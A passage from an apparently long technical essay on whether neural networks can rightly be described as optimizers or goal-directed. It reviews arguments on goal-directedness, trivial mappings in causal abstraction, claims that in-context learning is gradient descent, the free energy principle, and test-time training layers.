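Fernandez's test is whether treating a system as a maximizer is the *best* way to predict it. "Best" could mean taking the least effort. Someone playing against a chess program could work through its code by hand, but it is usually easier to predict its play by asking which move is most likely to win. "Best" could also mean having the shortest description. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" over and over. A program that models the world and then picks the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate, because the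 utility function would have to include the twitches anyway. In either sense, the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual behavior no longer gives a good reason to treat the system as a maximizer.

In a comment on Fernandez's essay, Shah objected that this proves too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. The objection works against the first version, which depends on what the observer knows. The second depends much less on the observer, although the length of a description varies with the programming language. Fernandez notes that switching languages changes how goal-directed a system looks by at most a fixed amount, but for a system as small as the line-fitting program, that amount could be larger than the difference in length between the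 competing descriptions. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who understands a system's behavior well enough to compare descriptions of it can probably answer the safety question directly.

Behavioral measures of goal-directedness avoid the empty case in a related way, by restricting the candidate goals or comparing the goal-based explanation with others.

Grace argues that coherence doesn't make any behavior impossible, but could still make some behaviors much more likely than others. She also argues that behavior can look coherent from outside when the system isn't coherent inside. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices,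 such as one that rewards agreeing to offers. But suppose the assistant actually values memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next. It is then wasting money by its own standards, so it or its makers have a reason to change it. Grace suspects that such changes usually make systems more goal-directed.

Commenting on the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different step, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". Grace then distinguished having goals weakly, as some drive toward something at least some of the time, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push a system from weak goals toward consistent, effective pursuit, though neither knew how strongly. So Grace's reply doesn't help show that a network has any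 goal at all.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised the more basic objection in the same discussion that Grace's second point relies on preferences inside the system, but she doesn't say which internal features count as preferences. In a footnote, Grace suggests that a preference tends to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, which again defines it by behavior. Answering Ngo would mean finding parts of the system that play the role of preferences. That requires mapping the system's parts to the terms of a theory, and such a mapping can also be empty.

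### Mappings that fit anything

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B while the atoms in a rock pass through four different arrangements. If we label the first and third arrangements "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. John Searle similarly argued that a wall could count as running a word processor. In both cases, whoever assigns the labels must already know the program's run, so the rock and the wall contribute nothing to working it out.

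According to Geiger and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers replied that implementation requires a match between causal structures. Each component of the program's state needs its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. For a rock to implement the comparison program, one part would have to carry the first comparison and another the second, and changing either part would have to change the output. Putnam's labels cover only a single run, not what would have happened with different inputs. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that relabeling a wall's molecular motion doesn't make the wall respond to distinct inputs with independent outputs.

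Neural networks respond to inputs, and their parts affect one another, so Chalmers's reply doesn't exclude them as easily. But they rarely store each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs. Researchers couldn't find the comparison program's variables in separate groups of neurons, but they found them after rotating the space of neural activity, which means treating weighted combinations of neurons as the variables. Allowing such a translation seems reasonable, but it raises the question of how complicated a translation may be.

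Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network implements any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
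3. In every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activity produces that output.
4. The network's neurons can be divided into groups that match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, each layer has an invertible map from its activity to a new set of variables, and under these maps the network responds to interventions exactly as the algorithm does. The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which insert values that some input would produce, either directly or after other such interventions.

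The second and third assumptions suggest why this is possible. Each layer's activity contains all the information about the input, so an unrestricted map can compute from it what the algorithm would do. For any answer the algorithm would give, the layer also has a pattern of activity that produces it, and the map can select that pattern. A network that solves the comparison task by adding up its inputs could therefore count as implementing the comparison program if it met the assumptions. The strongest grade of equivalence, a match under intervention, would then not distinguish the two methods.

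The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them from data. They measured how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records which person is giving, then names the other one. With a sufficiently complex map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of interventions, even though they can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network succeeds at the task. In another experiment, a network with random weights matched the comparison program on over 80% of interventions.

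But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for finding the map and for testing it, the match was poor. This suggests that the map had fit particular names rather than an algorithm in the model. Some maps were also hard to find. For an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer, every kind of map they tried got only about 50% of interventions right, probably because even their most complex maps weren't powerful enough.

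Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They allowed only maps from neurons to variables with the values 0 and 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

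The researchers first found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR without the rest. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a circuit of logic gates. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might run them. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm.

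Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one smallest successful mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

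These networks are tiny and their tasks simple, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on richer data might behave differently. They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if all the explanations support correct predictions and successful control. For attributing goals, uniqueness matters if the explanations differ on whether the network optimizes, which is what an equivalence claim was meant to settle. Two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons don't differ on this, but they do if one includes an objective and a search while the other has only a table of responses.

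Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They hold that a network really implements every algorithm for which a suitable translation exists, because the translation would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behavior. Anyone who adopts this position can't also hold that implementing an optimizer is enough to be one. Otherwise, any network that met the theorem's assumptions would be an optimizer whenever some optimization procedure solved the same task.

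### Ruling out the empty cases

Fixing the objective in advance removes the first kind of emptiness. The objective can depend on the input and on the option under consideration, but not on the network's own output. For example, it could be the squared error on the examples in a transformer's input. Researchers can check whether a claim is empty by testing whether it also holds for a network with random weights. Such a network always minimizes the squared distance to its own output, but it usually won't reduce the error on the examples. Adjustable parameters, such as the ten that GD++ needed to match a five-layer network, can bring back some of the flexibility if researchers fit them to the network's output.

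Researchers usually restrict mappings to linear maps, which include rotations. In the experiments on completing sentences with names, linear maps matched the algorithm well only as the largest model learned the task, while the most complex maps matched it almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive, but said they couldn't formally justify taking it as evidence that the model stores information linearly.

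Linear maps can also make a network appear to match a computation it doesn't perform. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with grammar. In a language model, one direction in the space of neural activity might separate sentences about men from sentences about women, and another might control whether the next verb is singular or plural. The two are unrelated in English, but a linear map can combine them into a single variable. Because that variable mixes gender with verb form, swapping its value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can push the model toward a different verb form. The model then seems to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, although it never uses that rule. The paper reports finding a map of this kind in a real language model.

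They also proved that a linear map of this kind exists under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and another must control the output. The third condition is that the groups are sufficiently distinct:

gap / spread > (m + s) / 2d

The gap is the smallest distance between any of the model's states and the threshold at which the second direction determines the output. The spread is the largest variation within a group along the first direction. Here m is the largest natural activity along the second direction, s is the threshold for the second direction, and d is the threshold for the first. The two directions also can't be parallel. These conditions don't require the model to use one direction to set the other. The researchers proved a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

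In a more realistic example, a program adding 27 and 64 might compute 7 + 4 = 11 and record that it has to carry a 1. Replacing that record with one from a sum that needs no carrying should change the answer from 91 to 81. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found a two-dimensional part of the activity where such replacements reliably changed the answer as expected. Deleting it only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't need the supposed carry variable to add.

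The carry variable had already passed swap tests on new pairs of sums, so predictions about interventions not used to find a mapping are more informative if the interventions are of a new kind, as deletion was. Another new kind is to change the subject matter while keeping the proposed algorithm the same. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child really uses the comparison program, the same method should work on a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. They also cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with a price stated in a different currency.

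The single attention layer's match with gradient descent does fairly well by this standard, since it extended to inputs larger than any in training. An especially informative test of whether a network optimizes would be to change the objective inside it and see whether the rest of the computation optimizes for the new one, a property called retargetability. A mapping that merely contains the right answers for the old objective gives no reason to expect retargetability.

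## Equivalences that held only under idealized assumptions

The close match between linear attention and gradient descent came from small networks trained only on regression. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) made a bolder claim about ordinary language models, calling GPT models "meta-optimizers" and describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. On this account, putting examples of a task in a prompt has much the same effect as training the finished model further on them.

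### The claim about GPT models

The derivation starts with a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. If gradient descent trains this layer on earlier inputs xᵢ, each of them changes the matrix by the product of an error signal eᵢ and the input xᵢ. The trained layer then outputs

W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The sum has the form of linear attention, with the earlier inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. Dai and colleagues then read this formula in reverse. They took an attention layer from a GPT model, dropped the softmax and a scaling factor, and separated the contribution of the examples from that of the question. If vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key of each example token and q is the query, the layer outputs

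Wq + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W + ΔW)q

Here W is the matrix the layer would in effect apply if the prompt had no examples. The examples act like a change to W, and the paper calls the values "meta-gradients".

Only the original direction involves a loss, because eᵢ comes from a gradient there, while in the reversed formula vᵢ is whatever the value matrix produces. Two tokens with keys 1 and 2 and values 5 and −7 act like a weight change of 1 × 5 + 2 × (−7) = −9, and any other values would also act like some weight change. In the construction for linear attention, the values were a line's prediction errors, so the sum was a gradient of the squared error. Without such a condition, the algebra shows that examples act like a weight change, but not that the change lowers any particular loss.

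The support for implicit fine-tuning therefore had to come from experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same examples, in the same order, in a single pass. Prompting corrected over 85% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected. Prompting and fine-tuning also moved the outputs of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger. For random changes, it was about 0.

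The prompted models' higher overall accuracy partly explains the 85%. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. With those examples, it correctly answered 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, slightly below its score on all questions. The gap of almost 19 points between prompting and fine-tuning is also a problem for the view that prompting is an implicit form of fine-tuning.

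As further support, the researchers added a term to attention modeled on momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent. This raised a small model's average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the term also gives recent tokens more influence, which they acknowledge is known to help language models anyway. They also acknowledge that softmax attention may work in a more complex way than their simplified version.

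### From "some weights can" to "trained weights do"

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that researchers were using evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. Hand-built weights and networks trained only on regression support at most the claim that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. They don't support the stronger claim that the weights produced by ordinary language training do this for any well-defined task.

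Shen and colleagues compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model that represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. At that size, the construction requires over 99.99% of the key and query entries and about 75% of the value entries to be zero. The researchers counted the weights in LLaMA-7B that were close enough to zero to qualify and found much lower proportions.

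This rules out the construction as written, but a network could do the same computation in rotated coordinates, where most of the zeros would disappear. Other requirements are harder to avoid this way. The projection matrix depends on the number of examples, so a fixed set of weights works for only one number of examples, but the number varies between real prompts. The researchers also found that during part of the training of the model GPT-J, its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing, so this ability doesn't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

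Their most general argument is about the order of examples. Suppose a training procedure is equivalent to in-context learning, meaning that a model given examples in its prompt always produces the same output as a model trained on them. If reordering the examples in the prompt changes the output, then reordering them in training must change it by the same amount. The proof subtracts the output for one order from the output for the other. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models do respond to the order of examples, so their in-context learning can't be equivalent to this kind of gradient descent.

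Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, replied that gradient descent is also sensitive to order when it takes one step per example, and that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned in this way. This answers the objection in principle, but in-context learning and gradient descent would also have to be sensitive to the same degree. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten orders. Its output probabilities varied more across orders with in-context learning than with stochastic gradient descent, which updates on part of the data at a time, or with Adam, a common refinement.

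They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples and compared it with the original model given the same examples in its prompt. They trained either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where earlier work suggested an inner model might be. Fine-tuning and prompting often disagreed about the ten most likely next tokens. The two agreed less than did two prompts containing the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy at sorting news stories was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

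This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which invites overfitting, while Dai and colleagues made one pass. Second, when Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, at different learning rates and stopping points, most pairs also agreed poorly. Poor agreement on likely tokens therefore doesn't show that two procedures are different algorithms, because these models were all trained by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis and concede that the universal version may be too strong to be a reasonable target.

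### What an untrained model scores

Deutch and colleagues also rechecked the similarity scores for GPT models and found a problem in the formula. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before measuring how it changed. Suppose prompting and fine-tuning each add an unrelated random change that doubles the output's length. Rescaling then halves the original output's contribution in both cases. Both measured changes include this loss, so their similarity is 0.25 even though the added changes are unrelated. That is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

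The comparison also lacked a baseline, so Deutch and colleagues repeated it on a model with random weights. On the corrected measure of output similarity, this untrained model matched or beat the trained one in four of five tasks. In one sentiment task, it scored 0.09 and the trained model scored 0.05.

An untrained model is a better control than the random changes that Dai and colleagues used as a baseline. Those changes didn't come from a transformer or depend on the examples, so a real model could beat them for many reasons unrelated to gradient descent. An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one and processes the same examples, and the researchers fine-tune it by the same procedure. It lacks only what training adds, including the ability to learn from a prompt, so its score can't be a sign that it learns in context by gradient descent. The score shows how much similarity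 the architecture and the measure produce by themselves, and only a trained model's lead over it can count as evidence.

The trained model did have such a lead on three of five tasks when the researchers compared changes in attention scores instead of outputs, on one of them by 0.31 to 0.05. Both measures also assume that every layer carries out its own part of gradient descent, so they could miss a correspondence that involves only some layers.

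Deutch and colleagues then identified a structural reason to expect a poor match. In a forward pass, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. In gradient descent, error signals travel backward from the output, so the change to an early layer depends on all the later ones, which a forward pass can't reproduce. They therefore tried a corrected procedure that produces a next-token prediction at each layer and updates the layer using only that prediction's error. Average similarity to in-context learning rose on three of four measures, including from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs. These scores are still low, and some of the improvement may come from the corrected procedure's larger updates.

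None of this counts against the regression results, because "gradient descent" refers to different things in the two lines of work. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights, where the loss is the error in predicting the examples' labels. In the regression work, gradient descent improves a small linear model that the network represents implicitly, and the loss is squared error. Citing both as evidence that transformers optimize combines two hypotheses with different objectives.

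### Other algorithms that fit

Even for regression, gradient descent may not be the best description of a deep transformer. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on problems with 20 input numbers and up to 40 examples. They trained a separate readout for each layer and compared its predictions with the successive steps of known algorithms. The predictions best matched those of second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

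One such method, iterative Newton, estimates the inverse of a matrix S that summarizes the inputs. Each step replaces the current estimate M with

2M − MSM

When the input is a single number, so is S. If S is 4 and the first estimate of 1/4 is 0.1, the next four estimates are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each step squares the relative error, which goes from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.6, it takes 15 steps to get from 60% to 0.03%.

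Each layer of the transformer from about layer 3 to layer 9 made about as much progress as three Newton steps. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The researchers then gave the inputs 100 times more variance in some directions than in others. Gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps.

Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's method in particular, since another second-order method also fit. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached a similar speed. They prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k steps of Newton's method. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) show that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts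 categories. These proofs, too, show that suitable weights exist.

The algorithm also depends on details of the architecture. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) studied a linear transformer whose two layers share weights, on problems with two input numbers. The best weights only rescale the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more.

Whether the network runs gradient descent or Newton's method hardly matters to the first premise of the argument from equivalence to goals, because both minimize the same squared error. Bayesian inference, a rival account that Ott mentions, would matter more. On that account, a language model uses the examples to infer which training task they probably come from, so it could answer well without reducing any error on the examples step by step.

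### Testing what pretrained models use

The GPT models and LLaMA-7B are now old, and none of the comparisons above involved changing a model's internal state to see whether its predictions changed accordingly. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this for hidden Markov models, where an unseen state changes at random with fixed probabilities and produces visible symbols, much as the weather affects whether people carry umbrellas. Predicting the next symbol well can require keeping track of the unseen state.

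They tested 12 pretrained models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on 75 versions of the problem. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm matched the models' predictions in every version. Three kinds of algorithm remained plausible. One fits a linear rule that predicts the next symbol from the last few, another fits a rule to combinations of those symbols, and the third uses the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. They proved that a transformer can run all three.

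To find out what a model uses, researchers read an algorithm's current estimate from the activity of Qwen-3-1.7B, replaced it with the estimate from a different sequence, and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly. They could easily read out a prediction based on the latest symbol alone. But when the task required tracking the unseen state, replacing this prediction had almost no effect, so the model wasn't relying on it. Replacing the linear rule's prediction had a stronger effect. In OLMo-2-1B, they could read out the ideal estimate of the unseen state, but even replacing all of a layer's activity at that position did not steer the output.

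The researchers conclude that language models appear to learn "gradient-descent-like approximations" that use a limited window of recent symbols. Their interventions support the limited window better than they support gradient descent, because replacing the rule's prediction doesn't show how the model arrived at the rule. Gradient descent can fit such a rule, but so can ridge regression, which the paper also lists among its methods and which can calculate the answer directly. The paper also cites D'Angelo and Flammarion's theoretical argument that language models learn in context through mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent.

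Actual fine-tuning can also make a model worse at learning from examples in prompts. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on one task had this effect. A prompt doesn't change the stored weights, so it can't damage the model's ability to learn from the next prompt.

### A weight update for every context

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea of implicit weight changes with much weaker assumptions. The result covers softmax attention and other layers that combine an input with a context, when the layer is followed by an ordinary neural network, as in a standard transformer.

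Suppose attention outputs 2 for a question on its own and 3 when examples come before it, and the next layer multiplies by a weight of 4. With the examples, the result is 4 × 3 = 12. The question alone would give the same result if the weight were 6, since 6 × 2 = 12. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding 2 to the weight. With lists of numbers, let a be the attention output without the examples, a′ the output with them and W the next layer's weight matrix. The smallest change to W that has the same effect is

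ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. The only condition is that a isn't zero. A standard transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, which requires a second correction, to a bias term. The researchers checked the full version on a 10-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

They then add the context one token at a time and write the resulting series of weight changes as gradient descent. In the example, the step size is 1/‖a‖² = 1/4. A loss of −8W has a gradient of −8, so one step changes the weight from 4 to 4 + 8/4 = 6, as required. But this loss has no minimum, since it keeps falling as W grows. It is also derived from the weight change it is supposed to explain, and the next token requires a new loss. They acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way, and point out that the result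 holds for any prompt and any weights, including an untrained network's random weights.

The identity shows that the effect of a context on a given question can always be expressed as a weight change, which makes it less surprising that prompting and fine-tuning can have similar effects. But a network that ignored the examples' labels, or whose answers got worse with every example, would also satisfy the identity, so it doesn't show that the network optimizes anything. The weight change also depends on the question, so a context doesn't generally correspond to one fixed set of learned weights. And the network never computes the change, unlike layers that engineers design to carry out updates as they run.

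With the added assumptions of linear attention and suitable weights, Dherin and colleagues' update becomes one gradient step on squared error, as in the earlier construction. In a transformer trained on linear functions, the implicit updates pointed in nearly the same direction as those of actual fine-tuning and reduced the error in a similar way. That result could have come out differently, so unlike the identity, it is evidence about the trained network. But it comes from regression, and the paper reports no comparable test on a language model.

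### The free energy principle

A dispute in theoretical neuroscience over Karl Friston's free energy principle has taken a similar course. The principle applies to systems that keep a boundary between themselves and their surroundings, as a cell does with its membrane. Free energy is a statistical quantity that is low when a set of beliefs explains the available data well. According to the principle, the inside of such a system behaves as if it were lowering free energy, and so as if it were inferring what is outside from what happens at the boundary.

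Recent versions of the argument pair the average state of the inside with the average state of the outside for each state of the boundary, so the inside average can serve as an estimate of the outside average. This may require very little of a system. For each temperature at a stone's surface, there is an average temperature at its core and an average temperature of the air, so one could read the core's average temperature as an estimate of the air's.

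The mathematics requires the boundary to be a Markov blanket, meaning that the inside carries no further information about the outside once the state of the boundary is given. A physical boundary alone does not guarantee this. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) showed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that different papers had defined this condition in ways that aren't equivalent. They also gave counterexamples to the original central result and found that key steps needed unstated assumptions. Where the result holds, it implies that the beliefs attributed to the inside exactly equal the true probabilities of the outside states. The interpretation as inference depends on this equality, and they judged that interpretation insufficiently justified. They added that the general ideas might still be worth pursuing.

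In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) examined linear systems with random noise, which are some of the simplest systems to which the principle might apply. The required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings, which excluded asymmetries between perceiving and acting that are normal in living things. They also found a problem with a step in the argument that treats the change in an average state as the average of the changes. The two can differ because the inside of a system depends on the system's history as well as on the present state of its boundary. For instance, the core of a stone may still be warm from the afternoon when its surface has cooled.

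Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied to criticisms by Biehl and colleagues in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They treated the criticisms as observations about an early formulation, discussed what kinds of coupling between the parts of a system the argument allows, and distinguished exact from approximate inference. Friston has also compared the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which can't be falsified, although models built with it can. That defense protects the free energy principle from counterexamples, but it leaves the empirical claims to the particular models. A biologist would need evidence for a specific model of a cell to show that the cell infers something about its surroundings in a sense that a stone does not.

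## Layers built to optimize whose objective may do no work

GPT models and living cells optimize only on a theorist's interpretation, if at all. Engineers deliberately build optimization into some other networks. The source code for these networks defines a loss and takes gradient steps on it, so the first premise of the argument from equivalence to goals needs no proof. If naming an objective ever helps predict what a network will do, it should help with these networks.

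### Test-time training

Test-time training began as a way to adapt a trained model to unfamiliar data by updating its weights on the test inputs. Engineers now also build it into layers that replace attention. Softmax attention stores the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the input. A test-time training layer instead keeps a small model of fixed size, whose weights change as the network processes the input. Researchers call these fast weights because the network's other weights stay fixed after training.

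For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. It takes a gradient step meant to bring the small model's output for the key, f(k), closer to the value. Then it feeds the query to the updated model and passes f(q) on to the rest of the network. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as memorization followed by retrieval.

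Designers mostly use one of two inner losses, the squared error ½(Wk − v)² or the dot-product loss −v·Wk. Suppose the small model is a single weight W that starts at 0, and the step size is 1. The input pairs the key k = 1 with the value v = 2, and later pairs the same key with v = 5. With the squared error, the first step moves W to 2 and the second moves it to 5, so the new value replaces the old one. With the dot-product loss, each step adds vk to W, which goes to 2 and then to 7. This loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as W grows, like the loss −8W in Dherin and colleagues' identity, and its gradient contains no prediction error.

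Ordinary, outer training still sets the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, so it determines what the inner loop is trained to memorize.

### More steps, reversed steps and missing queries

If the inner loop works as a memory, a better fit between keys and values should improve the network's answers, or at least not harm them. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three models, all of which use the dot-product loss. Two use a design called LaCT. One of these is a language model with 760 million weights, and the other is a smaller model that draws a scene from new viewpoints. The third model, ViTTT, classifies images.

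The researchers first ran trained LaCT models with more inner gradient steps per update than in training. The inner loss fell, as expected, but the models got steadily worse at both predicting text and drawing scenes.

They then reversed the inner loop, so that each step raised the loss, and retrained every model from scratch, which let the other weights adapt. In a third set of models, they fed the updated small model the key instead of the query. In standard attention, this would make each token attend mainly to itself.

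| Version | Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | New viewpoints: image fidelity in decibels (higher is better) | Image classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm on any task, and both slightly lowered the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The researchers also plotted the queries and keys of a trained viewpoint model and found that they occupied largely separate regions. The small model therefore receives queries unlike the keys it was fitted to, which makes it poorly suited to looking things up.

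The classifier's result is a little weaker than it looks. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) inspected the code and found that the ascent option reverses only one of ViTTT's two inner branches. The other, a convolution, still descends.

### The inner loop rewritten as attention

Liu and colleagues explain these results by rewriting the inner loop. Let W be the last layer of the small model and φ everything before it, so that f(x) = φ(x)W. By the chain rule, one gradient step of size η on any loss L changes W by φ(k)ᵀg, where

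g = −η ∂L/∂f(k)

The step may also change φ, to φ′. The output for the query is then φ′(q)(W + φ(k)ᵀg), and after many tokens it is

φ′(q)(W₀ + Σ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀgᵢ)

where W₀ is the starting value of W. The sum multiplies each gᵢ by the similarity between φ′(q) and φᵢ(kᵢ), which is what linear attention does with values, queries and keys. With the dot-product loss, g is simply ηv. The loss has dropped out of the formula, and what remains is a running total of keys times values, like the 2 + 5 = 7 in the example.

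On this description, none of the three results is surprising. Ascent flips the sign of every g, and the outer training can compensate by learning values of the opposite sign. Extra inner steps change the attention operation from the one the rest of the network was trained with. Replacing queries with keys does little because the layer processes the key both before and after the update, so φ(k) and φ′(k) can still differ.

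The rewriting also suggested that many features engineers had added to improve memorization might be unnecessary. The researchers removed them one at a time. Updating only the last layer of the small model lowered the language model's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93, and this version was best or tied for best on all three tasks. Removing all the features, which left plain linear attention, gave a perplexity of 16.80 for the language model, 25.73 decibels for the viewpoint model and 79.54% for the classifier. Most of the language model's decline came from removing the last feature, a step that orthogonalizes the gradient. Some of the simplified versions can also process many tokens in parallel, which made the layer up to four times faster.

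But the formula holds for any loss, so it can't by itself show that the loss has no effect on what the layer computes. With squared error, g is η(v − f(k)), where f(k) is the small model's current prediction, so the objective still affects what the formula treats as a value.

### When the direction matters

Hu proved that with a dot-product loss, ascent and descent are interchangeable under fairly general conditions. In the example, ascent takes W to −2 and then to −7, and a later layer that multiplies by −1 recovers the 7. This also works when the small model has earlier layers. Their gradient passes through W, so flipping the sign of W flips their gradient too, which cancels the switch from descent to ascent. Ascent from one set of starting weights therefore gives exactly the same outputs as descent from another.

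This weakens the ascent experiment as evidence against memory. Information stored with its sign reversed is still stored, and the model can use it as long as whatever reads it corrects for the sign. Retrained models could therefore do equally well with ascent whether or not their inner loops store anything.

Squared error doesn't have this symmetry. With a key of 1 and a step size of 0.5, descent replaces W with 0.5W + 0.5v, while ascent replaces it with 1.5W − 0.5v. Changing the sign of v corrects the last term but not the first, so descent still shrinks the old content of W and ascent still amplifies it. Hu trained a small classifier with squared error in both directions on an eight-class task. Over three runs, descent averaged 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%, so the network could adapt to the wrong direction but was less accurate.

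Hu also intervened on trained language models that use a version of squared error, without retraining them. These are the results for a model with 760 million weights, tested on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change to the inner loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 12.77 |
| Remove the part of the gradient that comes from the current prediction | 13.15 |
| Stop all inner updates | 54.18 |
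| Reverse every update | 2,595.69 |

The model clearly depends on its inner updates. But the damage from reversing them doesn't favor either description, because flipping the sign of every value in an attention layer would also disrupt the layers after it. Removing the prediction comes closer to testing whether the layer works by correcting errors, and it raised perplexity by only 3%.

The prediction contributes so little because the layer normalizes the small model's output before comparing it with the target, so stretching or shrinking that output has almost no effect on the loss. At the model's initial settings, the prediction's part of the gradient lies entirely in that scaling direction and nearly vanishes. Training restores some of it, to an average of 25 to 32% of the full gradient's size in the three models Hu measured. With that part removed, the gradient still depends on the current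 output through the normalization, so the layer may keep some ability to revise what it has stored. A novel may also rarely require that ability, and Hu proposes a test in which a stated fact changes partway through the text.

### Two correct descriptions
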